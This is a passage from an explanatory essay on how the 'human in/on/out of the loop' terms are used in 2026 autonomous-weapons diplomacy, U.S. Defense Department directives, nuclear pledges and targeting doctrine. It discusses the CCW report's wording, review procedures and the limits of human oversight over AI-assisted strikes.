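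On the last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to keep the paragraph listing the components of human control and judgement. That evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that let the group finish after midnight and still date its report 4 September. The group adopted the report by consensus.

*10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews by a campaigner who attended the talks, describes a dispute over the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that control is meaningful only if judgement comes first, and that with the new order a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also preferred the original order, while the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South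 Korea, wanted the new one.

The new order also separates "human" from "control", two words the American delegation had refused to join in March. A reader could now take the phrase to mean human judgement together with any kind of control, including control by software. This may be why the United States wanted the change, though that is an inference from the wording. Delegates and observers leave out "context-appropriate" when they refer to the phrase, but they may well be shortening it.

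Ireland and Norway won an addition that partly answers Egypt's objection. Under it, "regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement" to determine the measures that humanitarian law requires, and they have to implement those measures. The officer with the munition therefore cannot rely on its self-destruct timer alone. He has to consider whether two hours and 100 square kilometres are suitable for that place and day, and then set the limits he decides on.

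#### Which weapons the report covers

The report also changed the description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's paragraph 25, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results and without a human operator intervening. In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, the chair said for the record that a system's capability matters, not its purpose or main function.

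This avoids one difficulty with the loop terms. Patriot moves from "in" to "on" when its crew changes the mode, but it is capable of firing without the crew in either mode, so it would seem to be covered all the time. The same is true of Phalanx, at least if it can hit an aircraft with people in it. The measures on human control apply to any weapon that is covered, but being covered does not make a weapon unlawful.

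In an EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari warns that the description may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally" integrated, which excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final report requires only components "operating together", and in a network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that checks it may change from one attack to the next. States might therefore have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. The chair thought that the old and new wordings meant the same thing.

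The description leaves out cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The argument over this exception resembled the earlier dispute over "specific groups of targets" in the definition of "in the loop". OhmyNews reports that the Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the exception to refer to a "group of specific targets". The final text instead uses "the specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that a state could treat everyone who matched a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as one specific group, so that the description would not cover a machine that chose among them.

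The chair's recorded understanding largely addresses this fear. He said that the phrase means targets that the people responsible have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category and the weapon chooses objects within it, the weapon is still covered. The chair's statement makes Pakistan's reading harder to defend, although later readers may give it less weight than the text.

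The officer with the munition could use the exception only if he had identified the four radars. Even then, timing would be a problem because the munition selects the moment of attack within its two-hour window. It is unclear whether setting that window counts as determining the timing. If it does not, the munition is covered even when he knows where all four radars are.

#### What delegations cut

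Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but calls the text "significantly watered down" and holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. Delegations removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

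The negotiating text kept limits on targets, duration and area, according to 日本時事新聞. It also kept the ability to stop or neutralise a weapon, but only as far as feasible. Dropping predictability weakens these limits. If an officer does not know how his munition responds to unfamiliar signals, he can limit where it makes mistakes by confining it to 100 square kilometres, but he still cannot predict how many it will make. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the remaining measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This requirement may restore some of what the delegations cut.

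States also disagree about whether the wording on human control adds anything to the law. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey put on record its understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase. Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis of a protocol. Both joined the consensus, but the chair thought that every delegation had made difficult concessions and that they still disagreed.

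### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It endorsed the group's elements and gave the group two more years to turn them into an instrument, but it did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The governments had arrived with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 sets out on the basis of the conference papers:

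| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of member states | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
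| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In a paper dated nine days after the American one, the seven states wrote that the remaining disagreements should be addressed in negotiations, not in another round of discussion. In its report to the 2028 meeting, the group is to recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

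In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026), however, regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

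Nakamitsu has a point, since the previous mandate was only to collect elements and the new one is to write the instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so any government that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross also said before the conference that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. States had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not get into the final report.

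The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December. The Assembly could also start treaty talks outside the CCW, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

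The GGE is due to meet again from 1 to 5 March 2027.

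## Where the loop terms are still used

### A requirement that does not exist

The delegates in Geneva drafted their text without the word "loop", but American officials still use it to reassure the public. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that, under the department's Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported the statement in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026). The directive does not require this. The claim is also untrue of American practice if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because nobody approves each shot when Phalanx is in automatic mode.

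Human Rights Watch misread the directive this way in April 2013, only five months after the department issued it. It announced that the directive required a human being to be "in-the-loop", for now, for decisions about lethal force, and called it the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. It also warned of loopholes, since senior officials could waive the policy, which would last at most ten years unless the department renewed it.

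Michael Horowitz has tried to correct this reading. He helped define the three loop terms in his 2015 paper with Scharre, and later worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a May 2025 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, he points out that the directive does not contain the words "human in the loop" and that the omission was intentional. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies had made the same correction in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It also claimed that the phrase never appeared in any Defense Department policy, which is no longer true, since both nuclear policy and targeting doctrine now use it.

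Many people inside the Pentagon believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and Horowitz argues that fear of rules that don't exist has held back their development. He suggests that it may be time to abandon "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, because the terms imply continuous supervision in combat that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. Horowitz knows the Pentagon well, but he also wants it to adopt autonomous weapons faster. He does not name a programme that the misunderstanding delayed.

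A member of Congress who makes the same mistake, believing that a human in the loop is already compulsory, has less reason to vote for a law requiring one.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest confirmed version of the directive, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

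Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers then look for evidence that the controls and training work, that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that a full legal review is complete. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

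The exemptions help to explain why Human Rights Watch saw a requirement for a human in the loop. Applied to familiar kinds of weapon, the 2023 rules give these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Loitering munition that can attack only targets an operator has selected | No |
| The same munition with an added mode in which it selects its own targets | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
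| Supervised gun that fires at people attacking a base | Yes, because the exemption covers only equipment as targets |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No |
| Sea mine | The directive does not apply |

A manufacturer that keeps a human in the loop therefore avoids two reviews, but one that leaves the human out can still seek approval. Human Rights Watch treated keeping a human in the loop as the only lawful route, and the senior approvals as a loophole. Horowitz treats the approvals as an ordinary part of a policy that permits autonomous weapons. His reading is closer to the text, though a government that never granted an approval would in effect have the moratorium Human Rights Watch described.

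Because the review depends on whether an operator has selected the targets, its scope depends on how narrowly the Pentagon defines a target. In the 2023 directive, a "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. This is narrower than the Dutch advisers' 2015 wording, under which a Harpy could have counted as having a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a case the definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected.

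"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer than any of the loop terms. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive made clear what level is appropriate or who would determine it. For weapons that go through senior review, the reviewers in effect determine it, but the directive doesn't require them to publish their reasons. Just Security notes that the United States defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level changes with a weapon's operating environment.

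Horowitz takes the standard to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. One of his examples is a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. He counts the commander's authorisation and the operator's launch as acts of judgement, and compares the missile with today's radar-guided ones. But with today's missiles, the pilot is supposed to have chosen the target aircraft. If the new seeker chooses among several aircraft, the pilot would be out of the loop under Horowitz's 2015 definitions. In his 2025 account, he mentions only that the seeker has become smarter.

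He wants officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a human in the loop. That wording would be more accurate, because a commander always authorises an operation. But it would also be true of every weapon in the American arsenal, so Roff's objection to the loop terms applies to it too.

### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Washington Post report on the September talks in Geneva, still describes the January 2023 directive as the American rule, but this is weak evidence that nothing had replaced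 it.

The memorandum mentions neither a human in the loop nor human judgement. It emphasises the chain of command, and requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is very close to a human on the loop. If the Pentagon applied this definition literally to each attack, Horowitz's future missile would not meet it, because nobody could correct the missile after launch. The words "as needed" also allow a looser reading, in which correcting the software before the next mission is enough.

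A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing requirements into law. Horowitz supported legislation to protect the human role in decisions on force. But the bill did not define human judgement, so Congress would give the directive's standard legal force without making it clearer.

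### Nuclear weapons

American nuclear policy still uses the term "in the loop". In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, the United States pledged to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment".

Two other pledges refer to human control without mentioning a loop. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States has therefore accepted the word "control" for nuclear weapons, although it has resisted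 it in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

The difference in coverage matters more than the choice between "loop" and "control". The American review and the three-power paper also cover the actions that inform a decision, such as working out whether a satellite has detected a missile launch. The pledge by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Read literally, it would allow software to classify the signal and warn the president without an officer checking the warning first.

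Horowitz finds "in the loop" awkward even for nuclear weapons, but thinks it arguably makes sense because they are uniquely destructive and governments need to be clear that the decision belongs at the highest level. The phrase also fits nuclear weapons better than conventional ones for other reasons. The American pledge identifies the decision and the person who makes it, so it is clear which loop is meant. It also specifies the action a human must take, which rules out the everyday sense of "in the loop", in which the President would merely be kept informed. And because the pledge applies to "all cases", it doesn't need to sort many kinds of weapons into categories.

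The number of decisions matters too. When there are many, whether a human is "in the loop" is less important than how many mistakes the human catches. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. One person approving them in turn would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working without a break would have just under half an hour for each attack. If they missed one wrong target in every 200 they approved, they would still approve five wrong attacks a day.

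A decision to use nuclear weapons would be a single event, and no country has used them in war since 1945, so an official cannot slip into approving launches by habit. Requiring a human act is valuable even if the human is imperfect, because it prevents a software fault from starting a nuclear war by itself.

The requirement doesn't ensure that the human judges well. A president warned of an attack might have only minutes to respond and would depend on information that machines had collected and filtered. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position. Nuclear alarms are also rare, which makes it harder to learn from experience which ones to distrust. The word "informing" in the American pledge helps, provided that the officers who check a warning have some source other than the computer that produced it.

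### Doctrine, marketing and scholarship

The terms have also entered American targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The revision describes current systems as "human in the loop", "in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

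This use of "in the loop" differs again from the earlier definitions. If a computer proposes a target and an officer approves it, it is unclear which of them "initiates" the attack. Still, anyone who knows the terms can see from the passage that the Pentagon is considering a change from human action to human supervision. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe either arrangement, so a doctrine that used only that phrase could have hidden the change.

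Asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This claim is hard to test without knowing which decisions are critical. At the time, the Pentagon was investigating a strike that had killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base. NOTUS reports that the target data had labelled the school as a military facility and was reportedly out of date. If a human was in the loop, that person approved the strike or the list it came from, but the public can't tell from the official's statement whether anyone had checked the age of the data.

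Arms manufacturers use the terms to describe their products. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning that a drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. Just Security contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target. In the field, the operator is therefore reportedly in the loop. The two descriptions differ because the marketing covers what the drone can do, while the interview covers how people use it. Just Security uses the loop terms to explain this difference in two sentences.

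Just Security treats "in" and "on" the loop as the academic counterparts of the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes, and finds "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" no clearer. An encyclopedia entry published in September 2026 keeps the three loop categories but acknowledges that two of them differ only in degree. In a Georgetown journal the same year, DiNapoli argues that American policy should drop the loop terms altogether. Horowitz reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason. He fears the terms will make people expect too much supervision during an attack, while DiNapoli fears they will make people neglect those who act before the attack.

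### When the terms are good enough

The best defence of the loop terms is that they are short, widely understood and adequate for a first sorting of weapons. A journalist can use them to ask an official whether a person approves each attack, can only stop it, or can do neither. Replacements such as "appropriate human judgement" are less useful for this purpose, because an official can truthfully say that a drone allows such judgement without telling the journalist much about the drone.

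The terms also have an advantage as software does more of the targeting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so whether it covers a program at a headquarters depends on whether the Pentagon accepts that argument. Asking whether a human is in the loop avoids this problem, because the question applies whether the computer that selected the target is in the missile or in an office 500 kilometres away.

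This defence holds when the speaker specifies the decision and how people are using the weapon, and when nothing important depends on a borderline case. "Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop for each shot" meets those conditions, and a reader can then ask how many seconds the sailor has to intervene. "Our drones keep a human in the loop" is too vague, because it could refer to the launch, the choice of target or the final approval.

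The loop terms are hardest to defend when officials use them to end a discussion. A senator who hears that a human is always in the loop learns, at most, that someone approved something. To assess the human role in the Iranian school strike, the senator would need to know who approved the target, how long they had, what information they saw and whether they could have refused.
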